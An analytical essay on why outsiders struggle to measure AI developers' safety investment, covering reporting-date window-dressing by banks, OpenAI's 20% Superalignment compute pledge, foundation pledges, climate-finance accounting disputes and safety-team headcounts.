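Banks fund some of their business through repos, in which a bank sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This works like a short loan secured by the bond. A bank can let these loans expire just before its reporting date, hold fewer assets that night, and borrow again afterwards.

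Suppose a bank has capital of 40 and exposures of 1,000, which gives a leverage ratio of 4%. For the last two days of a 90-day quarter, it cuts its exposures to 900. The ratio it reports for the final day is 40/900, or 4.44%. That figure is accurate for that day, but the ratio was 4% on the first 88 days.

Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, used confidential regulatory data to measure this behaviour in the US tri-party repo market, where a clearing bank handles the transaction between borrower and lender. Non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion at every quarter-end, about a tenth of the market and more than double the $76 billion in assets that Munyan reports the market sold off during the turmoil of 2008.

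The pattern is strong evidence of window-dressing because it varies with the reporting rules. Many of the foreign banks reported their leverage as of the last day of the quarter, whereas US banks had to use averages over the quarter. A general fall in demand for repo at quarter-ends would not explain why banks that reported quarter-end figures withdrew so much more. Munyan could establish this without internal messages from the banks, but he needed frequent data on many banks over many quarters. For AI safety investment, outsiders have data for only one week from one developer.

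The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reported in its 2018 *Annual Economic Report* that the year-end drop in repo borrowing by major euro area banks grew from about $35 billion to more than $145 billion after banks began disclosing a new international leverage ratio in early 2015. Euro area banks reported quarter-end values, as did Swiss banks, which showed a similar pattern. The swings were smaller among British and American banks, which used averages.

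Averaging should reduce window-dressing because a brief cut in exposures barely changes the quarterly average. The bank in the example had average exposures of about 998 over the quarter, so its average ratio was 4.01%. To report an average of 4.44%, it would have to keep its exposures at 900 for the whole quarter, and then it really would be a smaller bank. The comparison between countries supports this reasoning but doesn't fully prove it, because British and American banks also differ from euro area banks in other ways.

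The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank regulation, found the evidence convincing enough to revise its disclosure rules in 2019. Under the revision, banks would publish their leverage ratio using daily averages for repos and similar transactions, alongside the quarter-end figure. Readers can compare the two to see how far a bank shrank for the reporting date. In 2024 the committee also proposed using averages for the measures that determine which banks are important enough to the world's financial system to need extra capital.

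AI developers currently have less to gain from such tactics because no regulator sets a minimum safety share. But they may find the tactics fairly easy, since a company can reassign many chips between jobs within hours, although interrupting a large training run would be expensive. If outsiders began to reward a high safety share and developers reported it for a single known week each quarter, the experience of banks suggests that some developers would raise their share just for that week.

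Reporting a daily average would remove most of the benefit of choosing a favorable week, but it would not settle which compute belongs in the total. The company in Dean and Larsen's example could average its figures over the whole year and still report either 4% or 11.1%, depending on which compute it counts.

### No sum for safety in the prospectus

Company accounts cover whole quarters and years, so they avoid the problem of relying on a single week. Anthropic's prospectus could therefore have been a better source than its July snapshot, but the draft that journalists saw gave no sum for safety research.

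The public version of 26 October does not appear to give an amount for safety either. The Indian Express covers the company's computing costs and losses, and thezvi goes through its cash and cloud contracts in detail, but neither reports a safety figure. They may have missed a line in a very long document. Thezvi also found that some financial figures in his copy were still blank, so a later amendment could add information. The amended filing that Rai describes refers to "our investments in safety techniques", but his article gives no amount for them.

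The omission is weak evidence that Anthropic has something to hide. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development spending, but not how it divides that money among research subjects. Any company that volunteered a figure for safety would have to defend its definition of safety spending to investors, who could sue if the figure proved misleading. That risk might make a company more careful with the figure than it would be in a blog post, but it is also a reason to leave the figure out.

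Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* mentions a $200 million commitment to study with governments how AI changes economies and society. A careless reader could mistake this sum in the filing for safety spending. Research on jobs and growth may be valuable, but it does not make a model less likely to deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. The $200 million is also a commitment rather than money already spent, so it cannot be compared with the $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026.

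## Counting pledges as spending

Companies prominently announce pledges like Anthropic's $200 million but often say little when they pay out the money, so pledges are easier to find than payments. Adding up announcements will overstate what developers have spent on safety so far, even if every developer eventually keeps its pledge.

### From announcement to use

Money or compute usually passes through several stages before it supports any safety work. In an invented example, a developer promises $100 million over five years for safety research at universities. At the end of the first year, its records show:

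| Stage | Amount | What the developer has done |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | $100 million | Published the promise |
| Budgeted | $20 million | Set money aside for the year |
| Committed by contract | $15 million | Signed grant agreements |
| Disbursed | $9 million | Paid the universities |
| Used | $6 million | Nothing further; the universities have spent this much |

The developer could describe any of these amounts as its support for outside research, and the largest is more than sixteen times the smallest.

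Announcements are easy to count twice. If the developer issued a separate press release about the first year's $20 million, a newspaper might add that amount to the $100 million that already includes it. Announced plans can also fall through. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10-gigawatt compute goal years ahead of schedule* reports that OpenAI had contracts for 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, but had also paused a project in the UK and dropped a site in Norway. A tally of announced data centres would have included chips that OpenAI never got.

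A budget is closer to real spending, but managers can cut it at the next review without telling anyone outside the organization. A contract is harder to get out of, but it may pay out only if the recipient meets certain conditions. Contracted compute may also be years from running. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company had about 1.9 gigawatts available at the end of 2025. That is less than a fifth of the 10 gigawatts it later had under contract.

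Paying out a grant creates another chance to count the same money twice. The developer reports the grant as its safety spending, the university reports its spending on the research the grant funded, and someone estimating the whole field's spending adds the two.

A university can usually spend leftover money the following year, but unused computing time can't be saved. If a safety team receives chips before its experiments are ready, the idle hours are lost even though the developer delivered what it promised.

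### What OpenAI promised in 2023

OpenAI made the best-known pledge of safety resources by an AI developer on 5 July 2023. It was starting a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the team.

OpenAI states the pledge twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the opening paragraph, the company says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it promises to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. The announcement, including the pledge, was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026.

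The words "to date" tie the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, regardless of what it acquired later. "Secured" could mean only chips already running, or also chips ordered but not yet received. The four years end in July 2027, and the announcement gives no interim schedule.

Some of this detail was lost as soon as others repeated the pledge. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) kept "to date", but also quoted a tweet in which Leike said "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", so readers could easily think OpenAI was promising a fifth of everything it would obtain by 2027.

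### What the team received

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned. A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, reported that the team had never received the promised compute. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its allocation came from OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reviewed every quarter, and that it never came close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

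Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for extra chips between these reviews. Kahn's sources said the company's leadership routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

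One source said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The team therefore did not know how much compute to expect in a given year.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, and he cites no compute records. Some of them may also have been angry about how the company had treated the team. But Leike had complained publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute", and the sources agreed on the main point, though they disagreed about details. Five said the shortage got worse after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the beginning. In April 2026, The New Yorker reported more specifically that the team had received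 1 to 2% of the company's compute.

The evidence that the team was short of compute is therefore fairly good. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because OpenAI still had more than three years to keep it when the team closed. On an even schedule of 5% a year, the team would have received only about 4% of the July 2023 total in ten months.

### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources to research on AI safety", and if not, what the real percentage was (US Senate, 2024).

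Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. He wrote that the company had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period" and continued to uphold the commitment. He added that this had always covered safety efforts across the company rather than one team. Altman made the same point on social media. Kwon did not say how much compute OpenAI had used for safety so far or give an end date.

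By then, people were describing several different pledges:

| Source | 20% of what | For what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Compute secured by July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment |
| Kahn's sources, May 2024 | Compute secured by July 2023 | The Superalignment team |
| US Senate letter, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | Safety efforts across the company |
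| Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) | OpenAI's computing resources | Safety-related research |

The original announcement supports part of Kwon's account. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute, so another team could have used some of the compute without OpenAI breaking its promise.

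The announcement does not support extending the promise to all safety work. In it, OpenAI describes the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation. A reader in 2023 would have had no reason to think that compute for those efforts counted towards the 20%. Under Kwon's description, that compute apparently could count, and so might the compute OpenAI now uses to monitor its own models.

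The change in scope made the promise easier to keep, and it came two months after reports that OpenAI was not keeping it. However, the senators had already used the broader phrase "AI safety" in their question, and the passage about many teams offers at least a partial innocent explanation for the reply. No public evidence shows that OpenAI redefined the pledge on purpose, and the pledge was so vague that the company's own researchers reportedly couldn't tell what it meant.

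### A fixed amount of a growing total

Even a developer that fully keeps a promise like this may give very little of its compute. If its compute in 2023 is 100 units, a fifth of that is 20, or 5 a year spread evenly over four years. If total compute triples every year, those 5 units are 5% of the total in the first year, 1.7% in the second, 0.6% in the third and 0.2% in the fourth.

OpenAI has grown at about that pace or faster. Friar puts its computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts of data centre power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Newer chips also do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) adjusts for this by expressing OpenAI's computing power as an equivalent number of H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. By its estimate, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year, and forecasts of data centre capacity pointed to a similar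 increase in 2026.

On these estimates, a fifth of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2023 equaled 20,000 H100s. The pledge could mean running 20,000 chips for all four years, which is one reading of "20% each year". It could also mean spreading a fifth of one year's computing over four years, which would use only 5,000 chips at a time.

| End of year | OpenAI's computing power, in H100s | 5,000 chips as a share | 20,000 chips as a share |
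|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,000 | 5% | 20% |
| 2024 | 400,000 | 1.3% | 5% |
| 2025 | 1,700,000 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 2026, if it quadruples again | 6,800,000 | 0.07% | 0.3% |

Someone who read that OpenAI would give a fifth of its compute to safety might expect a fifth of each year's total. That would have been 20,000 chips in the first year and 1.36 million in the fourth, or 1.8 million chip-years over all four years. The least generous interpretation of the pledge, running 5,000 chips for four years, comes to 20,000 chip-years. The most generous interpretation is therefore 90 times as large.

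These figures are rough because they apply each year-end total to the whole year. They also use the end of 2023, because OpenAI has not said what it had secured in July. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100s for the end of 2025, which would put the share for 5,000 chips that year between 0.2% and 0.4%. The meaning of "secured" matters more, because if it included contracts for five times as many chips as were running, every share in the table would be five times as large. The totals also include compute used to serve customers, so the shares of research compute alone would be higher.

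The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2% also depends on which total is used as the base. If OpenAI's total compute had doubled between July 2023 and the time the figure describes, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one. That would be close to the 5% a year needed to meet the least generous interpretation of the pledge on an even schedule, but still a small fraction of what most people understood the pledge to mean.

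Growth also lets a company keep such a promise late with a small share of its compute. If OpenAI had delivered nothing by the end of 2025, it could have provided all 20,000 chip-years during 2026 with about 0.3% of its compute at the end of that year. The researchers would have got the promised amount but lost more than two years in which they could have built on early results. So OpenAI's statement that it continues to uphold the commitment may be true without being much evidence of its current priorities.

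None of this shows that OpenAI chose the words "to date" to make the promise easier to keep. A company can sensibly promise a share of the compute it already has, because it doesn't know how much it will be able to buy later. But OpenAI knew its compute was growing, and it could have corrected the people who took the promise to mean a fifth of all its compute, including what it would add later.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

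Money pledges are simpler than compute pledges because dollars are a standard unit, but they can be just as vague about time and purpose. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would pay the money out. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) also found no time frame. The commitment would amount to $5 billion a year if spent over five years, but $1 billion a year if spent over 25.

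Only part of the $25 billion concerns AI safety. The total also includes Alzheimer's research, so a headline that put all of it under AI safety would be misleading. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) describes the resilience programme, one of the two areas, as covering the safety of AI models, the protection of young users, and preparation for biological threats, including natural ones. The foundation does not appear to have published a breakdown.

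The foundation announced in March 2026 that it would give at least $1 billion over the following year. This pledge covers many of the same causes as the $25 billion, so it may well be the first instalment of that sum rather than new money. Adding the two without checking could count the same money twice.

Payments so far have been much smaller. In 2024, OpenAI's non-profit gave about $7.6 million in grants. Observer lists two that clearly concerned AI safety: $1 million for a safety fund and $950,000 for superalignment research at the University of California, Berkeley. Together they made up about a quarter of the total.

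In 2025, the foundation provided about $41 million in grants, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is less than 0.2% of the $25 billion it had pledged, though it made the pledge only two months before the year ended. Almost all of the grant money seems to have gone to community organisations, because the foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 of them that December. If its 2025 accounts include those awards in full, at most about $1 million was left for everything else, including safety.

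Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called the December awards OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment to date, weeks after the $25 billion pledge. The description makes sense if a commitment counts only once it has named recipients.

The foundation is rich enough to pay. EconoTimes puts its interests in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. These are shares and rights to shares, so how much the foundation can eventually give depends on OpenAI's value and on whether the foundation can turn them into cash. It is too early to say whether it will keep its promise of $1 billion, because the year the promise covers ends in March 2027. Detailed tax records take longer. When the foundation announced the promise in March 2026, its latest public tax filing was for 2024.

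### Pledges that are easier or harder to check

A smaller promise by the same foundation shows that outsiders can follow a pledge with a clear amount and named recipients. In September 2025 it launched a $50 million fund for non-profits. It awarded $40.5 million that December and the remaining $9.5 million in 2026, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). The foundation then committed another $50 million, which it said was part of the $1 billion. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced 163 recipients of this second sum in October.

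These grants support causes such as local journalism, health services and the arts, so they do not belong in a count of safety spending, but they make double counting easy to see. Someone who added the second $50 million to the $1 billion, and then the $1 billion to the $25 billion, might count the same $50 million three times.

OpenAI's September 2026 cyberdefence pledge is much harder to value. The company promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its own security tools, according to The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026). Suppose a tool normally costs $100, OpenAI charges a hospital $40, and serving the hospital costs OpenAI $25. The company could value the subsidised access at $100 (the normal price) or $60 (the discount). If the hospital would not have paid full price, OpenAI gives up nothing and earns $15 on the sale.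 If the hospital would have paid full price, OpenAI gives up $60.

The hospital may be safer in either case, and protecting hospitals from attacks by AI is worthwhile. But $1 billion in discounts is not $1 billion in spending, and helping customers defend themselves is different from researching how to make models safe. Anthropic's $200 million for economic and social research is easier to value because it is a sum of money, but it isn't safety spending either.

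### The $100 billion climate promise

Climate finance shows how much two counts of the same pledge can differ, even when governments publish detailed records. In 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries limit climate change and adapt to it. They said both public and private money could count, but did not agree on accounting rules.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted $83.3 billion for 2020 and $115.9 billion for 2022, the first year above the target. The charity Oxfam estimated the true value of the support at $21 billion to $24.5 billion in 2020 and $28 billion to $35 billion in 2022, about a quarter to a third of the OECD's totals.

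Loans explain much of the gap. The OECD counts a loan at its full amount, although the borrower has to pay it back. Oxfam counts only the benefit of borrowing on easier terms than the market offers. Suppose a government lends $100 without interest, to be repaid in full after ten years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the repayment is worth about $61 today, so the loan contains a gift of about $39. The OECD would count $100 and Oxfam roughly $39. A loan at market rates contains no gift. Loans made up more than two thirds of the public climate finance in the OECD's total for 2022.

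Oxfam also leaves out private investment and export credits, which made up about $24 billion of the OECD's total for 2022, leaving almost $92 billion of public money. The rest of the gap comes from how Oxfam counts loans and projects in which climate is only one of several aims. A government might report the whole cost of a new road as climate finance because the road's drains can cope with heavier rain, whereas Oxfam tries to count only the climate-related part.

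The OECD assesses whether rich countries mobilised the sum they promised, while Oxfam estimates how much help poorer countries received. A promise to "mobilise" money from public and private sources can reasonably include loans. Neither organisation is neutral, because the OECD's members include the donors and Oxfam campaigns for more aid. Still, Oxfam's approach is better for judging how much rich countries gave up, even if its exact estimates are uncertain.

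The OECD's figures also include many sums as soon as a lender commits them rather than when it pays them out. A project that collapses before construction starts can therefore count towards the target without helping anyone.

The size of the gap in climate finance can't be used to estimate any gap in AI. The climate dispute involved many governments that gave several kinds of support, and both sides could use reports on what those governments had funded. OpenAI's compute pledge involves one company and one resource, but outsiders have no official record of how much compute the company has delivered. They can only calculate how much different interpretations of the pledge would require.

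### Why outsiders still want pledges

The climate promise also shows that a pledge can expose a shortfall. Rich countries had named a sum and a year, so everyone could see that they missed the target in 2020, even on the OECD's more generous count of $83.3 billion, which might have looked like a success without the promise.

OpenAI's pledge was useful in a similar way, despite its vague wording. It gave employees a reason to expect chips and gave Kahn a number to compare with what they received. The senators could ask a precise question about it, and OpenAI had to answer in writing. A developer that had promised nothing could have given its safety team very little compute without breaking any commitment, and would probably have faced fewer questions.

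If critics punish broken pledges but ignore companies that make none, developers will learn to promise less or use vaguer words. But a pledge that nobody checks gives a developer most of the benefit on the day it is announced. OpenAI's announcement also invited researchers to join the team that was promised 20% of the company's secured compute. Some of them may have chosen OpenAI partly for that reason, and they could not undo that choice when the team did not receive the compute.

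Outsiders have more power when a promise is part of an agreement with someone who can enforce it. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it in written agreements, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires the directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security. OpenAI made the compute pledge in a blog post. The senators who asked about it could publish the company's answer, but they had no agreement that let them demand the missing figure.

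## Hiring announcements and safety headcounts

Outsiders can track an AI developer's staff more easily than its chips. Researchers list their jobs on LinkedIn, and some who quit publicly explain why. But a company has more reason to announce hires than departures, so someone who follows only the announcements may think a safety team is growing when it is shrinking.

### What a hiring announcement leaves out

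The size of a team depends on five numbers:

staff at the end = staff at the start + hires + transfers in − departures − transfers out

A hiring announcement can be accurate but omit departures and the growth of the rest of the company. Suppose a company of 1,000 people has a safety team of 40. Over a year it announces 15 safety hires, but 18 people leave the team, which ends the year with 37 members. The company meanwhile doubles to 2,000 people, and the team's share of the workforce falls from 4% to less than 2%. To keep the share at 4%, the company would have needed a team of 80, which means hiring 58 people instead of 15.

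If the company also moved ten fraud specialists into the team, it could report 47 safety staff and growth of almost 18%. This would be relabelling if the ten kept doing their old jobs. Even a real transfer can distort a headcount if it is temporary, like Anthropic's transfer of 150 product engineers.

The headcount also counts a new hire the same as a veteran. If the 18 people who left had averaged three years on the team, they took 54 years of experience with them, and the 15 hires have no experience on that team yet.

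Adding up announcements from several companies creates another error. If a safety researcher moves from one developer to another and only the new employer issues a press release, the total rises by one even though the industry has gained nobody.

### An outside count of 373 people

The best-known count of safety staff at large developers appeared on 18 March 2026 in Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), a Bloomberg column based on an estimate by Glass.ai. According to the version in Mint, Glass.ai identified 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their estimated combined workforce of more than 11,000. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

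Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety work. Its wide definition covered alignment, keeping AI tools secure and preventing them from sending users into psychosis. It also included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws.

These choices raise the count. Olson describes the 373 as working full time on safety, but that is unlikely to be true of every bug bounty participant. Some participants may not be employees, in which case the 373 includes them but the 11,000 does not.

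Other errors make the count too low. A web search misses people who have no public profile or whose profile does not mention safety. It also misses the hours that other engineers spend on safety alongside their main jobs. Olson acknowledges that the analysis probably overlooked some relevant staff.

Out-of-date profiles can make the search undercount a growing team and overcount a shrinking one. If people typically take three months to update their profiles after changing jobs, the search shows roughly the team that existed three months earlier.

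OpenAI objected that the estimates were too low and said it had large and growing safety teams. Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed to safety across the company. Anthropic said the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". None of the three gave its own figure, and xAI did not respond.

Anthropic's phrase would make a reasonable definition, because a manager can usually say what someone's main job is. If the company knows that 119 is much too low, it presumably has at least a rough idea of a better number. It might still have innocent reasons to keep that number private, such as the trouble of defending it. But OpenAI claimed that its teams were growing, which is a claim about net change, and it could have supported this with headcounts from two different dates.

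The companies could be right that the count is too low. But even if the true number were three times as high, it would be about 1,120, or roughly 10% of the estimated total workforce of 11,000. Safety staff would still be a small minority, unless the workforce estimate is also badly wrong.

A narrower definition gives much smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. It lists 30 full-time equivalents in technical safety research at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 604 across all the organisations it covers. These are also estimates, partly inferred from research agendas and published work. Glass.ai's figure for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI is 254 people, more than five times the combined 45 full-time equivalents at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Glass.ai's later date and inclusion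 of xAI explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from Glass.ai's definition, which is broader than technical safety research.

### Members of technical staff

Job titles are a poor basis for counting safety hires or safety staff. AI companies call many of their engineers and researchers "member of technical staff", whether they train larger models or look for signs of deception in existing ones.

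A search by job title would have missed Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* took his title from his LinkedIn profile. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) reports that he had been listed as a member of an AI safety team, so a search that used the team listing would have found him.

Counting everyone with the title would include most of the people who build the models, and leaving them all out would exclude much of the safety team. A search therefore has to rely on what else people write in their profiles. Suppose 1,000 employees have the title and 100 of them work on safety. Half of those 100 mention safety in their profiles, and so do 5% of the other 900. The search finds 95 people, which is close to the true total of 100, but 45 of them do other work. If a company advised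 its safety researchers to say less online, the count would fall with no change in staff. It would rise if capabilities researchers started to describe their work as making AI "safe and helpful".

### The departures of 2024

Former employees can sometimes supply headcounts that a web search misses. In Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), former governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on AGI safety, of whom only about 16 were left in August 2024. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, and AGI safety research aims to prevent such systems from causing a catastrophe.

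On these figures, about 14 people, or 47% of the group, had left the company. Goldman names ten safety researchers who left that year, including Sutskever and Leike of the Superalignment team. Outsiders can check those ten departures more easily than the total of 30, which is Kokotajlo's estimate. He had resigned in April and openly criticized OpenAI, but he still had friends doing AGI safety work there.

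Hiring announcements leave out departures, whereas his estimate leaves out new hires because it counts only how many of an original group remained. If OpenAI had hired 20 AGI safety researchers during the same months, it would have had 36, more than before. Nothing in Goldman's article suggests that it did, and new recruits would not immediately have replaced the experience of people like Leike. It would also help to know how quickly other OpenAI staff were leaving, since a high departure rate among safety staff means less if the rate was similar across the company.

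Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". In the statement Goldman quotes, the company did not dispute his numbers or give its own.

The losses affected at least one safety rating. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". A developer trying to satisfy this grader would benefit from announcing new safety staff, and the grader would be unlikely to learn how many others had left.

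### OpenAI's head of preparedness

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, with base pay of up to $555,000 a year. The job attracted wide news coverage but dated from 2023, when OpenAI set up its Preparedness team under Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, to assess models for catastrophic risks before release.

Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that Mądry lost the post in July 2024. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning that included safety as a related part. Other researchers on the team left soon afterwards. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved to other work in spring 2025, and OpenAI spread preparedness work across several teams. The appointment after the advertisement therefore filled a post that had existed two years earlier.

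OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 3 February 2026 that Scandinaro had the job. Altman called him by far the best candidate he had met and said they would work together on "the changes we will need across our entire company". Scandinaro had spent about nine months at Anthropic and was previously a product manager at Google DeepMind.

According to Tang, the listing made the new head responsible for the safe development and deployment of OpenAI's systems, among other things. That responsibility is broad, but the published accounts of the appointment omit how many people he would manage and whether he could stop a release. Without those details, an outsider could count the appointment as one hire but could hardly judge its importance.

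The salary is also weak evidence of how much OpenAI invests in safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) puts OpenAI's annual revenue in August 2026 at about $40 billion, which is $555,000 roughly every seven minutes. The pay shows that OpenAI wanted a strong candidate, but the company could afford it without cutting much from other spending.

The safety organisation around Scandinaro changed within six months. In July, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). Saachi Jain temporarily took over his post. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, in the new position of vice president of research and safety.

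The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the newspaper's account that senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

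Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its original article and said the only change to the team was that Scandinaro no longer led it. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, and as Constantin notes, OpenAI did not dispute that responsibilities were divided by subject. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about whether several groups with separate leaders still count as a team. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, from the Italian news agency Adnkronos, reports that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on self-improving AI systems.

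If both the person hired to lead preparedness and his former staff stayed at OpenAI, the company's safety headcount did not change. But it no longer had one person leading all the preparedness work, as it had advertised in December. Nobody has published the team's size before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether hiring him led to any growth in the months before it.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI hired Scandinaro for show. Altman may have meant what he wrote in February and reorganised later for other reasons. But he announced the appointment himself, while the public learned from a press report that it had ended, and OpenAI named the executive now responsible only when it responded to that report. Many employers handle appointments and removals this way, so outsiders hear more about additions than losses.

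### When a team disappears but its members stay

OpenAI has dissolved three other safety-related teams since 2024. Adnkronos lists them, and reports from the time give some idea of what happened to their members:

| Team | What happened | Leaders and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 | Both leaders resigned; some members moved to similar work |
| AGI Readiness | OpenAI dissolved it in October 2024 | Its leader resigned; other teams absorbed the work |
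| Mission Alignment | OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026 | Its leader became chief futurist; the others moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | OpenAI denies dissolving it in July 2026 | Its head changed jobs; subject leaders report to the head of safety |

None of these reports includes a full staff list, so readers cannot use the number of dissolved teams to work out how many safety workers OpenAI lost. Suppose a safety team of 20 closes, five members leave the company, nine join other safety teams and six join product teams. The company's safety workforce has shrunk by 11. A headline about the closure suggests a loss of 20, while the company could accurately say that "most of the team is still here" because 15 remain employees.

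*OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team on 11 February. This was about a week after Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment. Josh Achiam, who had led the team, became chief futurist and then left the company by August. It is unclear how many of his former colleagues still worked on anything related to safety.

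Commentators have treated dissolved teams as evidence of a company's motives. After OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, a Lawfare commentary argued that the best explanation was that the company no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The closure, the resignations and the refusal of compute to the team are reasons to worry about OpenAI's priorities. But some of the team's members continued similar work elsewhere in the company, so the closure alone is weak evidence that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously.

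OpenAI defended its 2026 reorganisation by arguing that safety staff have more influence when they work closely with model developers. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is plausible because a researcher who finds a flaw early can help fix it before the company has promised customers a release date. But working so closely could make safety staff easier to overrule if the manager who hears their objections is responsible for finishing the model on time. A headcount would not show either effect, nor would it show whether Constantin is right to worry that no single team now has an overview of all the catastrophic risks.

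Departures of senior staff are easier to identify than changes inside teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four people with safety or ethics roles who left around July and August: Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. OpenAI was also replacing executives with no safety role, and one source told Axios that others saw the wider changes as an overdue removal of weak leaders. A list restricted to safety staff may therefore exaggerate what these departures show about safety.

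In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three warned that their dismissal could discourage colleagues from speaking openly, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A safety headcount would fall by three whichever account is correct, but if the researchers are right, it would not reflect the larger effect on the people who stayed.

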